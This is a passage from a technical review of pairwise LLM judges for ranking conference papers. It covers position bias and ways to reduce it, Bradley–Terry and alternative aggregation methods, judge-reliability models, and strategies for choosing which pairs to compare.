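Suppose the software always shows the paper with the lower identifier first, all 634 papers are equally good, and the judge picks the first paper 60% of the time. At CNPE's rate of comparison, each paper takes part in about 32 pairs. The paper with the lowest identifier always comes first and wins about 19 of them, while the paper with the highest always comes second and wins about 13. The Bradley–Terry model estimates quality from these wins, so the ranking partly follows the identifiers. Comparing more pairs wouldn't help, because papers with low identifiers would still win too often.

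Zheng and colleagues tested whether CNPE favours a paper because of its place in the pair. The algorithm that finds pairs of similar papers lists the lower identifier first, so a bias towards the first paper should make papers with low identifiers rank higher. The researchers plotted each paper's identifier against its position in the final ranking. With the untrained model, papers with low identifiers clearly tended to rank higher. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the correlation was no longer significant.

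This is good evidence that training removed most of the consistent preference for one position, but individual verdicts may still depend on order. A judge that favoured the first paper in half the pairs and the second in the other half would pass the test, even if most of its verdicts flipped when the papers were swapped. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the trained judge's verdicts flip. With 634 papers, the test could also miss a correlation smaller than about 0.08.

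Developers can reduce this distortion without training by randomizing the order of each pair, so that every paper comes first in about half of its comparisons. In the example above, a paper that happened to come first 19 times instead of 16 would gain only 0.6 of a win. Random ordering spreads the bias across the papers, but developers still can't tell which verdicts depended on position, and those verdicts add noise to the ranking.

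The statistical model can also estimate the advantage of coming first. *DIAL* (2026) traces this idea to work from 1977 that added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form:

P(*i* beats *j* when *i* comes first) = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub> + δ)

Here θ<sub>i</sub> and θ<sub>j</sub> are the papers' latent scores, and δ is the advantage of coming first. If δ is 0.41, the first of two equally good papers wins 60% of the time. The choice of comparisons affects whether the model can separate δ from quality. If papers from one group always come first and are compared only with papers from another group, a high win rate for the first group could mean either that its papers are better or that the judge favours the first position. This form of the model also assumes that δ is the same for every pair, which would not hold for GPT-5-mini's verdicts on the mathematics problems.

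### Training on both orders

An ordinary comparison reward already discourages position bias. If the better paper comes first in half of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the first earns the reward half the time, and one that can judge quality at all earns it more often. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that judges became steadily more consistent when the order was swapped as they trained on more data, and that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model CNPE starts from, improved substantially. But *ConsistRM* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved consistency by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.3 for a method that also uses the consistency of the model's own answers during training.

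Whitehouse and colleagues tried two stronger measures in *J1*. They included every training pair in both orders and processed the two versions in the same batch. They also used a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge gives the right verdict in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets half the maximum ordinary reward, but no consistency reward.

The table shows the results on PPE Correctness for models with 8 billion parameters, including the pointwise *J1*. PPE Correctness is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right. For the pointwise judges, "right in both" means that the better answer got the higher score, and the last column gives the share of tied scores. All figures are percentages.

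| Judge | Right in one order | Right in the other | Right in both | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing, untrained | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Comparing, trained on one random order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Comparing, trained on both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Comparing, consistency reward | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Scoring, untrained | – | – | 42.9 | 25.1 |
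| Scoring, trained | – | – | 53.8 | 9.4 |

Training on both orders of each pair made almost no difference here, probably because position already doesn't predict the better item when the order is random. On JudgeBench, it raised position-consistent accuracy from 36.6% to 42.0%, a difference of only 19 pairs.

The consistency reward had a clearer effect, though it made the judge more stable without improving its accuracy in a single order. Compared with training on both orders, it reduced flips by 8.1 points. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share judged wrongly in both rose by 3.3 points.

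The consistency reward didn't remove the bias either. On JudgeBench, the untrained model was right on 67.4% of pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training with the reward, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%. The gap had halved, but the judge now favoured the opposite position.

### Scoring each item alone

The pointwise judge got 53.8% of pairs right in the *J1* test, while the best comparison judge got 43.9%. Most of this lead comes from how the test counts a pair as right. A comparison judge has to pick the better answer in both orders, but a pointwise judge scores each answer once, so the order can't change its verdict. Random scores that never tied would be right on 50% of pairs, compared with 25% for random verdicts.

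The pointwise judge and the two comparison judges are about equally accurate. The pointwise judge's accuracy is 58.5% if a tie counts as half right. Averaged across the two orders, accuracy is 58.8% for the comparison judge trained on both orders and 58.3% for the one trained with the consistency reward. The judge with the consistency reward gives the same verdict in both orders on 71.3% of pairs and is right on 62% of those. The pointwise judge gives the two items different scores on more pairs, 90.6%, but is right on a slightly smaller share of them, 59%.

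Ties matter more in a ranking than in a test of single pairs. If 9.4% of the pairs among 634 papers had tied scores, about 19,000 pairs would be unordered, and each paper would be tied with about 60 others on average. If many papers were tied at the acceptance line, the organisers would have no basis for choosing among them. When a comparison judge changes its verdict on a pair because the order is swapped, comparisons with other papers can still separate the two.

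Averaging several scores breaks many of these ties. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per answer, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.7%. Breaking every tie at random would have given about 58.5%, so averaging also made the scores more accurate. The 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 74.8%.

Pointwise judges score each item separately, which removes the order of the items, but they can still have a position bias because their instructions usually list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with the scores in a fixed order and in a balanced mix of orders. The top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

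### Judging each pair twice

Developers can reduce the bias without retraining the judge by asking for a verdict in both orders and keeping it only if the two agree. The simplest way to handle a disagreement is to declare a tie. Entering both verdicts as separate comparisons in a Bradley–Terry model has a similar effect, because each item gets one win.

Guan and Du instead choose at random when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the solutions. Their system puts the solutions through a knockout tournament. In each match, five judges consider different aspects, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, and each judge sees the two solutions in both orders. Each judge has one vote, which goes to the solution it picked both times or, if its verdicts disagree, to one of the two at random. Across 15 combinations of problem set and solution-writing model, the judges had picked the first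 solution between 32% and 68% of the time, usually less than half.

A random vote favours neither position, but it can overturn the verdict of the consistent judges. Suppose two judges prefer solution A in both orders, and the other three change their verdict when the order is swapped. If those three vote at random, all their votes go to B one time in eight, and B wins. If they abstained, A would always win. A ranking built from many comparisons does not need a winner for every pair, so inconsistent verdicts can be counted as ties to avoid this noise.

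Letting the judge itself declare a tie can also reduce disagreements between its verdicts in the two orders. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and had the judge reflect on the summaries while assessing each criterion. Together, these changes reduced disagreements by 44% to 65% in every combination of judge and layout. But a judge that always answered "Equal" would also give the same verdict in both orders, so developers need to check how often it names a winner.

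Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of answers. Guan and Du estimate that their method can use about four times as many input tokens as judging solutions one at a time, since each comparison contains two solutions and runs twice. Judging CNPE's roughly 10,000 pairs a second time would add about 11 million tokens. CNPE could instead use those tokens to compare another 10,000 pairs once each, with the two abstracts in random order. That may improve the ranking more, because a judge that misreads an abstract is likely to misread it again when the order changes.

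It may be possible to judge twice only the pairs whose verdicts are likely to flip. Shaik and colleagues recorded the judge's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) just before its first verdict, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether that verdict would flip. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, the classifier rated the flipped pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. The classifier also worked on MT-Bench without retraining. The researchers didn't test how many judgements this method would save, and it requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for closed models.

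Developers can also randomize the order within each pair for the full ranking and judge a small sample of pairs in both orders to measure the bias. For CNPE, a sample of 200 pairs would add only 2% to the number of answers. If 30% of the verdicts in the sample flipped, the true rate would probably be within about 6 points of 30%.

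## How do many pairwise verdicts become one ranking?

A statistical procedure turns each item's wins and losses into a score and sorts the items by score. The simplest score is the number of wins, but this is misleading when some items face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model, which CNPE uses, accounts for the strength of each opponent. Most alternatives order CNPE's papers almost identically overall but disagree about the top 20.

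### Counting wins

Suppose a judge compares four papers as follows.

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | A wins 9, B wins 3 |
| B and C | 4 | B wins 3, C wins 1 |
| C and D | 12 | C wins 9, D wins 3 |

C has the most wins with 10, followed by A with 9, B with 6 and D with 3. But C lost three of its four comparisons with B, and B usually lost to A. C leads only because it was compared so often with D, the weakest paper. Ranking by percentage of wins puts A first, but still puts C (10 of 16) above B (6 of 16).

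Sports leagues avoid this problem by having every team play every other team equally often. In such a tournament, counting wins gives the same order as the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the stronger of two items is more likely than the weaker to beat any other opponent, and is favored to beat the weaker one, so it has more expected wins.

CNPE compares too few pairs for this. Each paper is in only about 32 comparisons, many of them deliberately with papers on similar topics. A paper on a topic with many strong submissions therefore tends to be compared with stronger papers.

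### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each item *i* a positive strength π<sub>i</sub>. The latent score θ<sub>i</sub> is the natural logarithm of that strength. The probability that item *i* beats item *j* is:

P(*i* beats *j*) = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>) = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)

An item of strength 9 beats an item of strength 3 with probability 9/12, or 75%.

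To estimate the strengths, the procedure looks for those that make the observed verdicts most probable. If w<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times *i* beat *j*, and the verdicts are independent, the probability of all of them together is the likelihood:

L = Π<sub>i,j</sub> [π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)]<sup>w<sub>ij</sub></sup>

Its logarithm is easier to work with, because the product becomes a sum:

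ln L = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> [ln π<sub>i</sub> − ln(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)]

At the maximum, a tiny change in any strength leaves this sum unchanged, so its derivative with respect to π<sub>i</sub> is zero. Let W<sub>i</sub> be the total number of wins for item *i*, and n<sub>ij</sub> the number of comparisons between *i* and *j*. Then:

W<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> n<sub>ij</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>) = 0

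Multiplying by π<sub>i</sub> and rearranging gives:

W<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> n<sub>ij</sub> π<sub>i</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)

The left side is the number of wins the item had, and the right side is the number expected under the model. The best strengths therefore make every item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

The argument also works in reverse. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) require expected and observed wins to match, and otherwise assume as little as possible about the win probabilities. This again gives the Bradley–Terry model.

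This condition includes only each item's total number of wins and its list of opponents. An item gets credit for facing strong opponents, regardless of which ones it beat. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three verdicts changes no item's total, so the scores stay the same.

### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and A beats C in 9 of 10. A has 12 wins, B has 4 and C has 2. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 reproduce these totals exactly:

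- A: 4 × 9/12 + 10 × 9/10 = 3 + 9 = 12
- B: 4 × 3/12 + 4 × 3/4 = 1 + 3 = 4
- C: 4 × 1/4 + 10 × 1/10 = 1 + 1 = 2

Here the model also matches the result of each pair. A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, so the model predicts that A beats C at 9 to 1. Real verdicts rarely fit this well. If A had won only 7 of its 10 comparisons with C, the fitted strengths would still reproduce each item's total wins but not the result of every pair.

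In most cases no formula gives the strengths directly, so a program starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. Zermelo's method rearranges the condition above into an update:

new π<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> [n<sub>ij</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)]

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same condition differently:

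new π<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> [w<sub>ij</sub>π<sub>j</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)] / Σ<sub>j</sub> [w<sub>ji</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)]

The table shows the ratio of the three strengths when a program updates A, then B, then C, starting from equal strengths.

| Passes through the items | Zermelo's update | Newman's update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| 1 | 4.8 : 3.2 : 1 | 8.1 : 3.4 : 1 |
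| 2 | 7.0 : 3.7 : 1 | 9.1 : 3.0 : 1 |
| Solution | 9 : 3 : 1 | 9 : 3 : 1 |

In simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's update took an average of 1,270 passes to converge, and Newman's took 12. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that theorists had not yet settled whether the faster version is always preferable. Both reach the same solution, so the choice affects only the computing time. For 10,000 verdicts, that time is negligible compared with running the judge.

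### When the model has no usable answer

Only the differences between latent scores matter, so the scale of the strengths is arbitrary. Newman fixes it by setting the geometric mean of the strengths to 1. The strengths in the example then become 3, 1 and 1/3, and each is the item's odds of beating an average item.

A more serious problem arises if the comparison graph, in which a line joins every two items that were compared, has parts with no line between them. If a judge compares biology papers only with biology papers and physics papers only with physics papers, we can't tell from the verdicts how the two groups compare, because doubling the strength of every physics paper would fit the verdicts equally well.

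Even if the graph is connected, the model may have no finite solution. A finite solution requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Otherwise, raising the winning group's scores always improves the fit. Zheng and colleagues check that their candidate pairs link all the papers, but this doesn't guarantee wins in both directions.

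The most common case is a single undefeated item. Any finite strength gives it some chance of losing, so a higher strength always fits the verdicts better and the best estimate is infinite. If two items are undefeated, both estimates are infinite, so the model can't rank one above the other. Zermelo's update keeps raising their strengths without reaching infinity, so the ranking a program prints may depend on when it stops.

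One solution is to leave such items out. Newman removed 3 of 66 monkeys from a dataset on dominance to obtain a usable network, but a conference can't drop its best papers. The other is to add a prior, an assumption about the items' strengths made before seeing any verdicts. Newman assumes that an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving each item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item.

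Suppose one paper wins all 5 of its comparisons and another wins 30 of 32, all against average papers. Without a prior, the first has infinite strength and the second has a strength of 30/2 = 15. With the prior, the strengths are 6/1 = 6 and 31/3 = 10.3. The second paper now ranks higher, as it should, because 5 wins are weaker evidence of exceptional quality than 30 wins and 2 losses.

Ties need only a small change. A program can count each as half a win for both items, or use an extended model with a separate probability of a tie. Newman describes a version in which ties are most likely between evenly matched items:

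P(tie) = 2ν√(π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>) / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub> + 2ν√(π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>))

The program estimates ν from the verdicts. If ν is 0.5, equally strong items tie a third of the time, and items with strengths of 9 and 1 tie 23% of the time. CNPE doesn't need ν, because its judge must always choose a winner.

The assumption that verdicts are independent is harder to repair. If a judge misunderstands an abstract, it may make the same mistake in all of that paper's comparisons. The model treats the 32 verdicts as separate pieces of evidence, so the score looks more certain than it is.

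### Thurstone's normal model

Thurstone assumed that a judge perceives each item's score as its true score plus a random error, and picks the item with the higher perceived score. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's model, while errors from a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, give the Bradley–Terry model.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a possible reason for each choice. If an impression is the average of many small signals, its error is approximately normal. If it is the strongest of many signals, the error often follows a Gumbel distribution. Nobody knows which description suits a language model better, but the choice makes little practical difference. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91%. Telling the two models apart would take thousands of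 comparisons between A and C.

### PageRank and Rank Centrality

PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, can also rank items from comparisons. A hypothetical walker starts at one item and repeatedly moves to an item that beat the current one, favoring those that beat it more often. Each item's score is the share of time the walker spends there. Beating a strong item raises an item's score more than beating a weak one, because the walker visits the strong item more often and so has more chances to move from it to the winner.

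In the worked example, the walker spends 43% of the time on A and 29% each on B and C, so B and C tie even though B beat C in three of four comparisons. The walker always leaves an item at the next step, however often that item lost, so the score doesn't fully account for losses. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (Selby, 2024) shows that dividing each score by the item's number of losses corrects this, and gives the Bradley–Terry strengths whenever the results fit that model perfectly. Here the scores are in the ratio 18 : 12 : 12 and the items lost 2, 4 and 12 times, so the division gives 9 : 3 : 1.

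The usual version of PageRank also has the walker jump to a random item 15% of the time. This connects separate parts of the graph, so scores always exist, but it breaks the exact link with the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, B and C would still tie.

Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) designed for pairwise comparisons, changes how the walker moves. At each step, the walker picks one of the current item's opponents at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won. Otherwise, it stays. The walker therefore stays longer at items that seldom lose.

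The example now gives exactly 9 : 3 : 1. A beats B three times out of four, so a walker on B is three times as likely to move to A as a walker on A is to move to B. Moves in the two directions balance when the walker is on A three times as often as on B. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) uses this balance to show that, with unlimited comparisons of each pair, the walk recovers the Bradley–Terry strengths.

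Negahban and colleagues found that, with limited data, Rank Centrality was as accurate as fitting the Bradley–Terry model directly. They generated the test data from that model, so the result doesn't show how the methods compare when a judge's verdicts don't follow it.

### Kemeny's ranking

Kemeny's method ranks the items in the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. It needs no scores or win probabilities, and every contradicted verdict counts the same, however far apart the two items are. In the worked example, the order A, B, C contradicts 3 of the 18 verdicts, and every other order contradicts at least 5.

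Kemeny's ranking can differ from the Bradley–Terry ranking even in a balanced tournament. Suppose a judge compares each pair of A, B and C five times. A beats B 3 times, A beats C 3 times, and B beats C all 5 times. The Bradley–Terry model puts B first because B has 7 wins and A has 6. Kemeny's method puts A first because the order A, B, C contradicts 4 verdicts and B, A, C contradicts 5. The rankings differ because the Bradley–Terry model treats B's wins over C as evidence of B's quality compared with A's, since one score has to explain all of an item's results. Kemeny's method uses those wins only to place B above C.

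Negahban and colleagues link Kemeny's method to the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the true ranking. The most likely true ranking is then the one with the fewest disagreements. Finding it is very hard for large collections because the number of possible orders grows so quickly, so programs usually approximate it. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a greedy method, which makes the best available choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones.

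Kemeny's method also may not produce a single ranking when comparisons are sparse. If a judge has compared only 5% of the pairs, for example, many orders may tie for contradicting the fewest verdicts.

### Judges of unequal reliability

Developers sometimes combine verdicts from several judges. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a careful judge's verdict counts no more than a coin toss by a poor one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability γ<sub>k</sub> for each judge *k*:

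P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = σ(γ<sub>k</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>))

If two items' latent scores differ by 1, a judge with a reliability of 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a reliability of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. The program estimates the reliabilities and the scores together, without labels. Judges whose verdicts fit the common scores well get a high reliability, which gives their verdicts more influence on those scores.

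Treating all judges alike distorts the scores, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. Suppose three items have latent scores of 2, 1 and 0, one judge has a reliability of 2, and another guesses at random. If their verdicts are pooled equally, the top item beats the middle one 69% of the time, and the middle one beats the bottom one equally often. From those two rates, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would predict that the top item beats the bottom one 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%, so no set of scores fits all three pairs.

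Xu and colleagues simulated such data and calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true score 95% of the time. The intervals did so when the researchers estimated a separate reliability for each judge. When they pooled the judges, more comparisons narrowed the intervals around the wrong values, so the intervals contained the true score less often.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) takes a similar approach, mainly for ratings. It estimates how sharply each judge's ratings rise with quality and where the judge sets the boundaries between ratings, so it can account for leniency as well as unreliability. A pairwise version uses verdicts instead of ratings and can model each judge's tendency to declare ties separately. This version uses a held-out 20% of the verdicts to decide which features to include.

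Ahn tested 100 random five-judge panels drawn from ten language models. The judges rated summaries, dialogue responses and translations, and Ahn derived the pairwise verdicts from these ratings. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Method | Summaries: 50 | Summaries: all 1,600 | Dialogue: 50 | Dialogue: all 360 | Translations: 50 | Translations: all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
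| Bradley–Terry | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.708 | 0.685 | 0.444 | 0.359 |
| Bradley–Terry with reliabilities | 0.536 | 0.557 | 0.719 | 0.700 | 0.445 | 0.349 |
| AGORA, pairwise | 0.538 | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.363 |
| AGORA, ratings | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

Estimating reliabilities helped with summaries and dialogue, while AGORA's other features added little. The pairwise methods did much worse on the full set of translations because Ahn limited each judge to 25,000 pairs, so each translation appeared in only two or three comparisons. The ratings covered every translation.

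The verdicts contain only information already in the ratings, so it's unsurprising that using the ratings directly worked better. The test doesn't show what would happen if the judges compared the items themselves, which can reveal differences that separate ratings miss.

All these methods measure reliability by agreement. If most judges prefer long answers, a judge that ignores length will look unreliable and lose influence. Ahn acknowledges that the combined result inherits any bias the judges share. With a single judge, as in CNPE, there is nothing to weight, because the judge's reliability only stretches or compresses all the scores.

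### Eight methods on the same verdicts

Zheng and colleagues applied eight methods to CNPE's verdicts on the 634 ICLR papers. Besides PageRank, three of them treat the verdicts as a network:

- **Eigenvector centrality** gives a paper credit for each win in proportion to the beaten paper's own score.
- **Katz centrality** does the same but also gives every paper a fixed basic amount.
- **HITS**, another method for ranking web pages, gives most credit for beating papers that strong papers also beat.

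The other four methods are Thurstone's model and three versions of the Bradley–Terry model. The plain version has no prior, another finds the most probable set of scores given a prior, and the third draws many plausible sets of scores instead. The final column shows the share of papers each method correctly classed as accepted or rejected.

| Method | Spearman's rho | MAP@20 | Correct decisions |
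|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.407 | 0.46 | 70.7% |
| Katz centrality | 0.410 | 0.46 | 70.7% |
| HITS | 0.364 | 0.39 | 67.8% |
| PageRank | 0.409 | 0.54 | 71.6% |
| Thurstone | 0.409 | 0.61 | 71.6% |
| Bradley–Terry with prior | 0.412 | 0.59 | 71.9% |
| Bradley–Terry with sampling | 0.412 | 0.63 | 71.9% |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.409 | 0.71 | 71.9% |

The choice of method hardly affects the overall order. Seven methods have a rho between 0.407 and 0.412, a range far smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.04 in each figure. All three Bradley–Terry versions classify 456 papers correctly, and PageRank and Thurstone's model classify 454. HITS does worse, probably because it gives too much credit for beating papers that strong papers also often beat, which tend to be weak. Zheng and colleagues didn't include simple win counting, so the comparison doesn't show how much correcting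 for opponents' strength helps.

MAP@20 varies far more, from 0.39 to 0.71, because the methods disagree about the first 20 places. Changes there barely affect rho. Reversing the first 20 places of an otherwise perfect ranking of 634 papers would lower rho from 1 to 0.99994.

The order at the top is also the hardest to estimate. A paper that wins half of its 32 comparisons has a latent score with a standard error of about 0.35, ignoring uncertainty about its opponents. For a paper that wins 90%, the standard error is about 0.59, because nearly every verdict is a win, which gives little information about how much better the paper is. A paper with a 95% chance of winning each comparison would win all 32 about 19% of the time, so some of the best papers may be undefeated. The plain model can't rank undefeated papers against each other, and a prior can change their positions relative to papers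 with one or two losses.

Such changes can greatly affect MAP@20. If the first 19 papers are above the acceptance threshold and the 20th is below it, MAP@20 is 0.95. Swapping the first and 20th papers lowers it to 0.82, even though the list contains the same 20 papers. This 0.13 drop is slightly larger than the difference between the plain Bradley–Terry model (0.71) and the version with a prior (0.59). The two versions differ much less on NDCG@20, another measure of the top 20, scoring 0.82 and 0.80.

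The gap in MAP@20 is therefore weak evidence that a prior makes the ranking worse, especially since the version with a prior has a slightly higher rho. The 0.71 is probably also somewhat optimistic, because Zheng and colleagues chose the plain model for performing best overall on these same test papers. The other seven methods average 0.52. Recalculating MAP@20 on many random subsets of the verdicts would show how much of the plain model's lead is luck.

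## Which pairs should be compared, and how many?

CNPE gets a useful ranking from about 32 comparisons per paper, and with that many, random pairs work almost as well as carefully chosen ones. Using earlier verdicts to choose the next pairs can save many comparisons, especially when only the top of the list matters.

### Counting comparisons

CNPE's 10,000 or so comparisons cover 5% of the possible pairs. A judge that never made a mistake would need fewer to rank the papers. The usual estimate for sorting *n* items, *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*, gives about 5,900 comparisons for 634 papers, and merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 5,317. No method can guarantee fewer than 4,993, because no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders still possible.

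A knockout tournament takes only 633 comparisons, since each match eliminates one paper, but it finds only a winner, and a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best paper. If the best paper has a 90% chance of winning each match, it will win all nine or ten of its matches only 35% to 39% of the time.

Judges make mistakes, so each paper needs enough comparisons for the mistakes to average out. If a paper wins about half of its *m* comparisons, the standard error of its latent score is roughly 2/√*m*, ignoring uncertainty about its opponents. That is 0.71 for 8 comparisons, 0.35 for 32 and 0.18 for 128, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

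### How CNPE finds similar papers

CNPE uses two kinds of pairs: papers on similar topics and papers matched at random. Zheng and colleagues find the similar ones with an algorithm they call GBR-BR (Graph-based Ranking with Bidirectional Retrieval). They avoid fixed subject areas because research fields overlap too much. The algorithm has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each paper into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each paper, the program retrieves the 50 papers with the most similar numbers.
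2. A second model reranks these candidates by relevance, with a cutoff at 25.
3. The program combines the two papers' rankings of each other into one weight. If paper *i* ranks paper *j* at position r<sub>ij</sub>, and *j* ranks *i* at r<sub>ji</sub>, the weight is 50 − r<sub>ij</sub> − r<sub>ji</sub>.
4. The program checks that the pairs with positive weights connect all the papers. If they don't, it raises both limits and starts again. Otherwise, it sorts the pairs by weight.

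If B is third in A's list and A is tenth in B's, their weight is 37. Using both ranks matters because similarity searches are often lopsided. A broad paper on language models may appear in hundreds of other papers' lists, but its own list holds only a few papers. As written, the algorithm drops a pair if only one of the papers appears in the other's list, because it treats the missing rank as infinite.

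Pairing similar papers lets the judge compare fine differences in quality, but a ranking also has to place different topics relative to each other. Suppose only four comparisons link the papers on two topics. Even if the scores within each topic were known exactly, the estimated gap between the topics would have a standard error of about 1, and a gap of that size changes the chance of winning from 50% to 73%. With 100 links, the standard error would be 0.2. Zheng and colleagues add the random pairs to supply comparisons across fields and help the judge generalise during training.

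### Which pairs matter in training and testing

Zheng and colleagues removed each kind of pair in turn, either from training or from the final test. The last column averages eight measures relative to the full system.

| Pairs used | Spearman's rho | MAP@20 | Average of eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds throughout | 0.409 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Training: similar only | 0.360 | 0.48 | 87.9% |
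| Training: random only | 0.353 | 0.37 | 83.6% |
| Test: similar only | 0.401 | 0.69 | 98.9% |
| Test: random only | 0.409 | 0.70 | 98.4% |

Training on only one kind of pair, similar or random, lowers performance by 12.1% or 16.4%, while testing on only one kind lowers it by just 1.1% or 1.6%. The unstable MAP@20 metric somewhat inflates the drops from training, which are about 9% and 12% without it. The difference between training on similar pairs and training on random pairs is too small to show which is better.

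The test results suggest that CNPE could skip GBR-BR when it ranks new papers. Random pairs give the same rho, and with 32 comparisons per paper, the chance that any paper is left out is less than one in a billion. The similarity search matters more in training, where the judge has to learn to tell related papers apart.

### More papers or more pairs?

Zheng and colleagues also ranked random subsets of the test papers, varying the number of papers and the share of pairs compared, with 30 runs for each combination. Rho rose with both, but adding papers raised it more than comparing a larger share of pairs. They conclude that a larger set of papers makes the relative judgements more reliable.

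A simpler explanation for at least part of this effect is that, at a fixed share of pairs, each paper in a larger set takes part in more comparisons. Comparing 5% of the pairs gives each paper about 5 comparisons in a set of 100 papers and about 32 in a set of 634. Testing whether the size of the set itself matters would require keeping the number of comparisons per paper constant.

### Matching items with similar records

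GBR-BR chooses pairs by topic before the judge has given any verdicts, so it may often pair items of very different quality. An adaptive design uses earlier verdicts to choose later pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the difference between two scores is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 if one item wins 90% of the time, so the even match gives almost three times as much information. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) found in simulations that choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the true order best when noise was low or moderate.

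Swiss tournaments, familiar from chess, apply the same idea in rounds. *SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) used one to build a test for search engines that look for related mathematics problems. For each of 1,000 problems, a language model compared 150 candidates two at a time, judging which was more relevant. The first round paired candidates at random. In later rounds, the program started with the candidate that had the fewest wins and paired it with the unpaired candidate whose record was closest, excluding any it had already met. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the verdicts into scores.

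Twenty rounds required at most 1,500 comparisons per problem, instead of the 11,175 needed to compare every pair. The order from 20 rounds disagreed with the order from the full set of comparisons on about 700 pairs, or 6%, and further rounds improved it little. For 634 papers, 20 rounds would take 6,340 comparisons, though a larger set may need more rounds.

To check the rankings against human judgement, two of the researchers chose the more relevant candidate in 200 examples. The Swiss ranking matched their choices 78.0% of the time, the ranking from all pairs 79.0%, and the ranking from random pairing, with as many rounds as Swiss, 75.6%. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that Swiss pairing is better than random pairing, but the difference is only about five examples. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 75% of the 20 examples they both judged.

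Adaptive designs also have to wait for verdicts before choosing the next pairs. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) describes a system that compares each candidate solution with four random others and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The system can run all these comparisons at once, whereas a Swiss tournament has to finish each round before pairing the next.

Unequal sampling can also distort the scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, frequently compared pairs have more influence on the fitted scores. Two designs can therefore produce different rankings from the same judge, even with unlimited data. This affects CNPE, which compares similar papers more often. Giving less weight to the pairs that the design was more likely to choose can correct the distortion.

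### Finding only the best item

Many systems need one good answer rather than a complete ranking. For example, a programming assistant may write 20 solutions to a problem and submit only the best. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pivot tournament for such cases. Most comparisons in the tournament involve a few leading candidates, called pivots.

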